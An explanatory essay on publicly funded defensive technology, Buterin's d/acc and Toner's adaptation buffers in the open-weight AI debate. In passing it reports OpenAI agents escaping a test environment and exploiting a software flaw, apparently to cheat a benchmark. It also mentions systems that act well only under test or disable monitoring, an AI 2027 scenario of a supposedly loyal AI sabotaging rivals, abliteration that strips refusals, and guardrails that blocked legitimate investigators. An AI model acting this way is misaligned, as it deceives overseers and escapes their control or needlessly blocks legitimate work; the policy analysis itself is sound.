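# Public Funding of Defensive Technology in the Dispute over Open and Restricted AI

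## The two camps and what counts as defensive technology

Defensive technology means tools that reduce the harm an attack can do, such as vaccines, patched software, early detection of outbreaks, and signed photographs and video. Governments have paid for vaccines and disease surveillance for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. People on both sides of the dispute over how freely companies may release powerful AI models now recommend these tools. Those who want legal limits on the most capable models often add that society should prepare for models that escape those limits. Those who want developers free to publish their models often reply that preparation is a better answer than limits. Both camps can support spending on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, while disagreeing about almost any AI law put to a vote.

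### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven degrees of access from fully closed to fully open. The step that matters for risk is the release of the weights to outsiders.

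Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a listing, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has rehosted or saved. Fixes are also harder to distribute. The operator of a closed model can repair a flaw for every customer on its own servers, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

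The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people do with it, because it runs on the user's own hardware. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An open-weight model's built-in refusals are weak protection as well, because a user can train the model a little further on chosen examples until it complies (fine-tuning) or strip out its tendency to refuse (abliteration). CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

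Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights. Closed weights can also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

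### Restrictionists and open-source advocates

Restrictionists favor legal or practical limits on developing, releasing or accessing the most capable AI models, though they want quite different things.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's site, he also rejected a ban on open weights, so a restrictionist need not favor a ban. Tests matter only if someone can act on a bad result, and *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that Amodei had argued in June for giving the government the power to block deployment. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza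 Garcia, 2026) described a House bill, introduced in July, that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

Other proposals would restrict exports of chips and weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), in the national security law publication Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, partly to hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. China's own draft export rules would cover models above certain thresholds, including one of two trillion parameters, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A government can evidently want to hold weights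 back because of technological rivalry as well as safety.

People at the far end want AI development to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in a 2023 *Time* essay for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. A milder demand, concerning the speed of development, has more support inside the industry. Willison (2026) notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter.

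Open-source advocates oppose limits on publishing model weights, but they too disagree about why. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the Cato Institute argues, mainly on libertarian grounds, that the greater danger is the harm government restriction would do to innovation and liberty. Vagle (2026) takes a constitutional approach in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. He thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing regime to carry First Amendment protections regardless.

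Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with many corporate signatories, makes the commercial case that open weights spare customers from depending on a single provider or paying frontier prices for ordinary tasks. Microsoft has a stake in the matter because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to its customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Microsoft among the firms in a position to do so.

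Nvidia, the chipmaker, argues for open-weight AI on security grounds. In a blog post quoted in Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the company wrote that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines are slow when speed matters most. An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators used open-weight models because the guardrails on closed models had misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

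The decentralists fear concentrated power, whether companies or governments hold it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is in this camp. His program, d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

These positions partly overlap. The Manhattan Institute wants leading American laboratories to publish capable open models on a regular schedule in exchange for antitrust protection, but only after the models pass independent risk evaluations. Although the proposal favors openness, its testing requirement is close to Amodei's position.

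### Four kinds of defense, and who pays for them

Biological defense includes medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that a country develops or stockpiles against a biological threat. Cyber defense includes finding and patching software flaws before an attacker uses them. Information defense includes provenance, a verifiable record of the origin of a photograph or video and any edits to it. General resilience covers measures that help whatever the cause of a failure, such as a rehearsed plan for restoring hospital or power services.

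Some tools don't fit neatly into these groups because they help both attackers and defenders, as a program that finds software flaws does. How much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders is its offense-defense balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and AI may increase it. Open-weight models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Nvidia and Microsoft treat wide access to them as a defense, while Amodei replies that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers. So "invest in defense" may mean buying vaccines or leaving models open, and supporting vaccine purchases doesn't commit someone to a position on open models.

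Markets underfund many of these defenses because they are public goods, which benefit people who did not pay and protect one person without reducing the protection of others. Suppose that repairing a flaw in a free software library costs $200,000 and would save $1,000 for each of the 10,000 firms that use the library. The firms would save $10 million in total, but no single firm will spend $200,000 to save $1,000, and each would rather wait for another to pay. The same problem arises whenever the repair would save each firm between $20 and $200,000, because the total savings exceed the cost but no firm gains by paying for it alone.

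The argument is strongest for shared code, outbreak detection, and vaccines against diseases that have not yet appeared and therefore have no customers. It does not cover everything on the list. A firm's own backups, for example, mostly protect that firm, and firms do buy them. AI developers also have weak incentives, since they bear only part of the harm from the risks they create. Governments can respond by promising to buy a product before it exists, giving tax credits, or making developers liable for harm. Liability makes releasing a model more expensive, so an open-source advocate could support the tax credit and oppose the liability rule even if both funded the same defense.

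### Complement or substitute

Some people want both defensive technology and restrictions on AI. They treat the two as what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. They might argue, for example, that a year's delay is more valuable if vaccine makers use the year. Others treat defensive technology as a substitute, meaning that it can replace restriction, and offer it as a reason not to restrict AI.

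Advocates seldom say whether they see defensive technology as a substitute for restricting AI or a complement to it. One way to find out is to ask whether they would want more restriction, less, or the same if the defense were fully funded. Those who would want less treat defense as a substitute, and those who would want more treat it as a complement in the economist's strict sense. The answer "the same" is ambiguous. A restrictionist who gives it usually means that defense and limits are separate layers and that neither removes the need for the other, which is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents resilience and technical safeguards. Someone who never wanted restriction had none to give up, so it is more useful to ask whether they would accept limits if the defense failed. A consistent civil libertarian may say no, in which case defense was never the reason for their position.

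The answers do not always match the rhetoric. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want safeguards, resilient societies and release standards to reinforce one another, which suggests that defenses and restrictions are complements. Yet they would also let developers release a model when it is safe under current conditions, and better defenses improve those conditions. Under their scheme, a well-defended society could allow more open models, so stronger defenses would mean less restriction at the margin. Tse and colleagues reach a similar position by making societal resilience one of four factors in setting the threshold for release. A person can consistently want limits now because the defenses are unfinished and expect to relax them later. Amodei seems likely to keep the testing requirement itself the same, since he wants tests to measure the risk of each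 model, though stronger defenses might change how many models fail.

Judging a particular proposal also requires knowing who would pay for it, who would profit, and whether people from both camps have endorsed or funded it. Support from one camp alone is weak evidence of agreement, even if the proposal is broadly worded.

The other question is whether the defense can arrive in time. Full funding doesn't guarantee a finished vaccine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. The time available depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls the time available for such preparation an adaptation buffer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research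 Priorities* estimates the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Amodei expects defense against an engineered pandemic virus to take years even in the best case. If both are right, a vaccine program that starts when the capability first appears will finish too late, even if it is fully funded.

### Misuse and loss of control

Vaccines, patches and signed media mostly protect against misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. Loss of control is a different risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about its likelihood. Some think it implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

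The two risks share some remedies. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, apparently to cheat on a benchmark. People regained control, so the episode does not meet the definition, but patching the flaw would have blocked the models just as it would have blocked a criminal. Staff who can keep essential services running when an AI system fails would also help with both risks.

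Better media provenance does not address the problem of a system that behaves well only when it detects a test, or that disables the tools its operators use to monitor it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly recommends research on societal resilience for misuse of open models, and treats systems that undermine oversight as a matter for evaluation, alignment and control methods. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than proprietary release does.

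This affects how some restrictionists answer the question about full funding. Amodei might worry less about biological attack if defenses became fast enough. Yudkowsky's case for a moratorium rests on the danger of AI systems that nobody can control, so a complete stock of vaccines would give him no reason to drop it.

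## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration and the reply that it is too slow

Vitalik Buterin's program, d/acc, began as a reply to a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023 in praise of markets and faster technological progress. A month later, in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that technology has done far more good than harm and that delay does harm, but that people must choose which technologies to speed up because the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to good choices. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Differential acceleration means developing some technologies ahead of others, an idea he credits to writers in the effective altruism movement. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised him for combining ideas that people often think conflict.

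### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin divides defense into four domains, two of which concern the physical world. On the large scale, he cares more about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail than about missile shields, because he expects those failures to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. On the small scale, he wants clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions.

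Buterin divides digital defense into cyber defense and information defense, according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. He counts protecting wallets as cyber defense because everyone agrees that a hacker who empties one is the attacker. Tools for judging whether a political claim is misleading fall under information defense, since people disagree about such claims. His favorite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. He concedes that some of these tools do more to help people agree than to repel attacks, and that the word "defense" fits them loosely.

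Buterin also argues that liberal institutions do best where defense is easy. Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons partly because mountains protect it from invasion, while the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of government. Technology can also make defense easier. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to police people who spread disease, and if computers are secure, they have less reason to spy on users to catch hackers. The argument about technology is stronger than the one about geography, for which Buterin offers a few historical illustrations without testing them against mountainous countries with authoritarian governments, such as North Korea.

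In a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, defended the combination by asking what happens when someone drops one element.

- Without the defensive element, powerful tools spread widely, to attackers as well as everyone else. No single group dominates at first, but there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then never gives up power.
- Without decentralization, the authority in charge may itself cause the harm. Buterin's example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from research that governments funded, and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne. The origin of the virus remains in dispute.
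- Without acceleration, society forgoes the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He grants that nuclear nonproliferation has worked so far, but does not think such strategies can work forever.

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, speaks for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which favors progress as fast as possible. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z, he and Buterin argued over whether anyone can steer AI progress. Buterin was more troubled by criticism from the opposite side of the debate.

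### The objection about time

AI safety researchers told Buterin that his plan would suit a world with half a century to prepare. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) three years after that, they argued, society must slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. That would require regulation that will upset powerful people. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and admitted that he had offered no specific way to slow anything down.

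Buterin was wary of bills like California's failed SB-1047, which would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He thought training cost was an unreliable measure of a model's power, and pointed to DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese model trained for about $6 million. He also thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He rejected the complaint that the bill threatened open source, because it covered only the most powerful models.

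Buterin's first proposal was liability, which lets people sue over harm without requiring legislators to predict the technology. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and add the companies that run or build models, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested holding the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A company that runs a laboratory or data center would then have a reason to secure it against every AI, including open-weight models that their developers can no longer control.

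Such a rule would reduce the free-rider problem but not remove it. If the $200,000 library repair saved each firm $5,000 under the rule, up from $1,000, no firm would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering more than 40 of those firms would save money by doing so. The rule would work less well for a small hospital with old computers, which would be a victim of the attack as well as a defendant and could not pay for a disaster anyway.

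If liability were too weak, Buterin would support what he calls a soft pause, in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. In the more advanced version, a secure component in each industrial AI chip would stop it from running without three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one body would have no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is one reason he aims for less than 100%.

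Most of the world's industrial chips would need the component before the warning signs appeared, because it can't be added after a chip leaves the factory. Any one of the three bodies could also halt the whole industry by refusing to sign, since all three signatures are required. This would give the bodies a great deal of power in a program meant to avoid central control, although they could use it only to stop everyone at once.

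Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. The time these measures provide is valuable only if people use it to build defenses. He claims that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, but he gives no calculation. Defense and restriction are therefore complements at first in this plan, but good enough defenses would make another pause less necessary.

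His later statements lean further toward restriction. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) wrote that slowing superintelligent AI is still good and favored a treaty on the most advanced hardware. The techniques that make hardware secure would also help inspectors verify the treaty. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an Israeli news report, describes a proposal to let development continue but pause it if a preset trigger occurs, such as a pandemic, a jump in unemployment from automation, or signs that people are losing control.

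In November 2026, days after voters in ten states had decided 41 local measures on data centers, Buterin endorsed slower growth in computing power. According to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he reasoned that better algorithms would let today's data centers do in four years what larger ones could do in two, so society would lose little and gain time to "harden the world" against cyber and biological threats. The soft pause was a tool for emergencies, but he was now supporting restraint before any emergency had occurred.

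### Would the defenders keep up?

Buterin's 2025 essay on *AI 2027* contains his most concrete argument that defense can work even if AI moves quickly. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI appears by 2027. In its worst ending, an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3, and stronger respiratory immunity by 1.5.

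Multiplied together, the effects of the three measures give a factor of 18. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves 0.7 to 1, at or just below the threshold under which an outbreak dies out. But the multiplication assumes that the measures do not overlap and that nearly everyone adopts them. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that a civilization able to cover the prairies with factories by 2030 could also install air filters.

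Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that the defenders in his scenario have no trustworthy AI to install defenses. The leading company wrongly believes that its AI is loyal, and that AI uses its lead to buy up, outcompete or sabotage anyone who might build a defense. He feared that loyal AIs six months behind would lose, and doubted that a company could take the time to make its AI loyal and still stay within three months of the frontier. Yudkowsky, who commented before reading Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought a six-month lag was tolerable because both a takeover and installing physical defenses would take years.

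The disagreement therefore depends on how close the second-best AI stays to the best one, and on whether anybody can trust it. This is why Buterin considers hostility to open source risky. He wants capabilities to spread widely enough that no single actor gets far ahead, although he does not think publishing a model makes it good to push the frontier faster. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open source and about longer timelines leaving more room for defense. He still wanted international coordination over the most powerful systems, because some threats are too hard to defend against. He gave the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor.

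### Paying for defense without a central planner

Buterin also cares about public goods because a company that gives up control of its product, as d/acc recommends, gives up many of the usual ways of charging for it. He complains that the leading vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and hardware are proprietary, which reduces public trust in them. But he accepts the criticisms that officials have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning and that funding committees tend to reward whatever sounds good or whoever knows the right people.

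His earlier answer was quadratic funding, which he helped to develop and which Gitcoin Grants, a funding program in the Ethereum community, has used. Many people make small donations, and a matching pool adds money according to a formula. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the pool pays the difference between that total and the donations. The number of donors therefore matters more than the sum they give, as three projects that each raise $100 show.

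| Project | Donations | Total under the formula | Paid by the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak-detection code | 100 people give $1 | (100 × 1)² = $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Air-quality sensor | 4 people give $25 | (4 × 5)² = $400 | $300 |
| Vaccine manual | 1 person gives $100 | (1 × 10)² = $100 | $0 |

If the pool held only $5,100, half of the $10,200 it owes, the organizers could pay each project half its match.

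The square roots are there so that self-interested donors will fund a public good at its efficient size. Let cᵢ be donor i's donation and S the sum of the square roots of all the donations. An extra dollar from donor i raises the project's total by about S/√cᵢ dollars. If each extra dollar the project receives is worth vᵢ to that donor, a self-interested donor keeps giving until vᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, so vᵢ = √cᵢ/S. These values add up to S/S, or 1, so the project grows until its last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to all the donors together, which is the efficient size. The result fails if people cheat. One person who splits $100 equally among 100 false accounts collects a $9,900 match, so the system must be able to check that donors are separate people.

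Quadratic funding can also produce poor results when donors are honest, because it tends to become a popularity contest in which a visible app raises money and the obscure code beneath it gets nothing. Buterin's newer design, deep funding, tries to trace credit back to that code. Jurors answer narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, because people are bad at judging a project's value to humanity. Their answers form a graph of dependencies. If an app earns $1,000 of credit and owes 30% of it to a cryptography library, which owes 20% of its share to a compiler, then $300 passes to the library and $60 of that to the compiler.

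Jurors cannot judge every link in a large graph, so each gets a small random sample. Anyone may enter an AI model that estimates all the links, and the final weights come from the mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers. The method depends on how well the sampled answers represent the rest of the graph.

Neither mechanism raises the money it distributes. With n equal donors, the pool pays 1 − 1/n of the total. For the $200,000 library repair, 10,000 firms need to give a fifth of a cent each, or $20 in total, and the pool must supply the other $199,980. A government could usefully divide part of a research budget this way, especially among maintainers of open-source software. But these mechanisms could not replace the budget, because someone must fill the pool every year and a vaccine maker needs a buyer who will commit to large orders years ahead. Buterin's stated aim is smaller.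 He wants to let people who work on good open-source projects continue without "unacceptable compromises".

A deeper problem is that a neutral formula treats defensive and offensive projects the same way. Buterin himself wrote that a fully neutral quadratic system "would fund both sides of a war". He proposed letting Gitcoin's donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. Someone still has to decide which projects count as defensive, and that gives planners back some of the power he wanted to take from them.

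### The offense-defense balance

That decision is hard because few technologies have a fixed character. Buterin concedes that people will classify some technologies imperfectly and that a technology's role can change over time, but he thinks the principle holds despite unclear cases, as the idea of freedom does. Biology is a hard case for the principle. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange uses work by the research organization RAND to argue that biology favors attackers. Pathogens copy themselves, while vaccines have to be made in factories. One vial costs far less than billions of doses, and an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and keep trying. Defenders, however, have more money and can work openly.

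In such a field, a tool that helps both sides equally makes matters worse. Moulange gives the example of protein design, which can improve a pathogen about as easily as a vaccine. He would favor forensic methods that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, since they deter attackers and give them nothing to use. His argument would narrow d/acc considerably, because it would exclude neutral tools in biology.

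In cyber defense, Buterin expects a superhuman bug finder to help attackers while only they have it, and to help defenders once every developer can run it before releasing code, because software has a finite number of flaws and its author can look for them first. But The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) reported his warning that AI-accelerated mathematics could weaken the elliptic-curve signatures that protect cryptocurrency, and perhaps lattice methods, a family of codes that engineers had expected to survive quantum computers. He recommended simpler constructions based on hash functions where possible. Cryptography is among the oldest tools in d/acc, and a mathematical advance could weaken it even if everyone had access to that advance.

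Even a defensive system can make conflict more likely. A country with a good missile shield can strike first with less fear of retaliation, so its rivals may build more missiles or attack before the shield is ready. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. Buterin favors defenses that "armor the sheep" over those that hunt wolves. This largely avoids the problem for ventilation, vaccines and secure software, because rivals have little to fear from them. It does not avoid the problem for missile shields or military AI. Buterin is ambivalent about military technology, since enthusiasm for it assumes that the strongest power will usually be in the right.

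### What people have built under the name

Moulange complains that researchers publish an AI tool, promise that it will speed up vaccine development, and never check whether vaccine developers need it or can use it. He wants funders to confirm demand first, give defenders early prototypes, and run randomized trials that measure how much a tool helps expert defenders, as researchers already do for novices who might misuse AI. He also wants governments and companies to give trusted defenders the best models before others get them. Early access would speed up defense, but it departs from Buterin's program, which aims to keep people safe without assuming that the right people are in charge. Moulange uses the shorter label def/acc and largely leaves out Buterin's emphasis on decentralization.

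Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies, adopted the same label for a program in London and San Francisco. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised the program's terms. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks, then 12 weeks of help raising money, and Entrepreneur First received an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It is hard to find a public account of what those companies had delivered by 2026, let alone of whether defenders used it. The d/acc Research Group's *Introduction* describes a project to examine the philosophy, so the group's product is analysis.

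The most tangible results come from Balvi, a fund that predates the term d/acc. Balvi and a related body, CryptoRelief, grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. Buterin lists Balvi's grants for germ-killing ultraviolet light, air-quality monitoring, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which looks for epidemics in public data. Balvi requires its projects to be open source. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and a day of d/acc talks at Devcon, an Ethereum conference. He also reported the growth of Community Notes and prediction markets, though these would exist without his program. He has an interest in some d/acc work, since he says better software verification and secure hardware would also protect Ethereum.

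## Adaptation buffers: preparing before a capability spreads

The researchers who told Buterin that his program was too slow were asking how much time defenders would have. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) offers a way to estimate it. She accepts most of the restrictionist case. She agrees that AI is getting better at coding and science, which could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. She also agrees that some people will try, that society can't reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. But she disagrees that the only way to manage the risk is strict nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI out of most hands indefinitely.

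### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

Her objection starts from the cost of training. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive because developers use more chips each time, but matching any particular level of performance gets cheaper because chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made this point in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, using the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Training it in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and 29 organizations had by 2024 trained 56 models that each took more computing power than GPT-3.

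If the cost kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $10 million in two years, $1 million in four and $100,000 in six. These figures are only illustrative, because they extrapolate from one example and Mosaic was selling a service. An official who wanted to keep the capability away from terrorists would have to watch a handful of companies at first, then thousands of firms and universities, and eventually private individuals.

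Toner calls this a fixed-capability target because the policy tries to control one level of ability however cheap it becomes. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large uranium stocks and a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Help with biological weapons and help with hacking infrastructure are both fixed capabilities, because a terrorist needs only a good enough model, which may be well short of the best.

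A frontier target is a policy aimed at whichever systems are most advanced. It can stay effective for longer, because training those systems may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which few organizations can buy. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build a giant cluster. Buterin's soft pause is a frontier target because it exempts consumer hardware.

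### The strategy Toner was answering

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

- Compute security would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses, inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said, and chips could report their own location.
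- Information security would protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. The authors consider protection against the most capable states implausible.
- AI security would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of people who need sensitive biological help. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

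Their case depends on the offense-defense balance. They would spread a technology widely if it favors defenders, and limit it if it favors attackers and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. They put biology in the second group, much as Moulange does, along with power and water systems, whose operators often can't install a patch because the system must keep running or the software's maker has closed. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. For biology, they want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

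That threshold is a fixed capability, so such an agreement could work while only a few companies could train such a model, but it would have to bind smaller and smaller developers as the cost of training fell. Toner says Hendrycks and colleagues are explicit that prevention should last indefinitely. The 14 April 2025 edition of their paper is less absolute. It says that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" but gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. On that wording, Hendrycks and colleagues want to buy many of the same defenses as Toner, but they disagree with her about how much control is justified in the meantime.

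### When a buffer opens and closes

An adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a specific dangerous capability. It ends when the capability becomes widely available, usually through an open-weight model. The first closed model with the capability normally appears in between. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help with this.

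Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, building the best available AI into defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she lists checks on orders for synthetic DNA, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Much of the list doesn't involve AI. Some people hope that each new model will defend against the last one. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but someone still has to build the newer model into products before the older capability spreads.

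Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures more systematically by tracing harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps, for example by keeping a model closed. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three.

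- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more costly. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and the police could make punishment more likely.
- Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff and let fewer people open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen.

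Sorting measures this way helps in planning for a buffer, because some take much longer than others. An electricity company may be able to write and rehearse a repair plan in a few months, while replacing its control software could take years. A government with a short buffer might therefore get more from remedies than from an ideal defense.

The paper calls adaptation a complement to controls on AI. It also says that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness, so anyone who wants open models has a reason to fund adaptation. Adaptation complements restriction while society is unprepared and partly replaces it once society has prepared. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from adapting to warming, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

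Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. People can start it earlier by forecasting better, for instance with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. Developers can also make it end later, and she approves of the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She accepts that this is a limited form of nonproliferation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also put resilience first, are more skeptical of restrictions.

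### How far open models lagged in 2026

The diffusion lag is the part of the buffer that researchers can measure, usually by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open ones. On an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many test results, the leading open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025.

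In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking skill. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for specialists with more than ten years of it. They also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. They matched each open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, an open model made by Z.ai, trailed by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on the long attacks.

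The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on tests that covered more than hacking. The newest cyber estimate, dated 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
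|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

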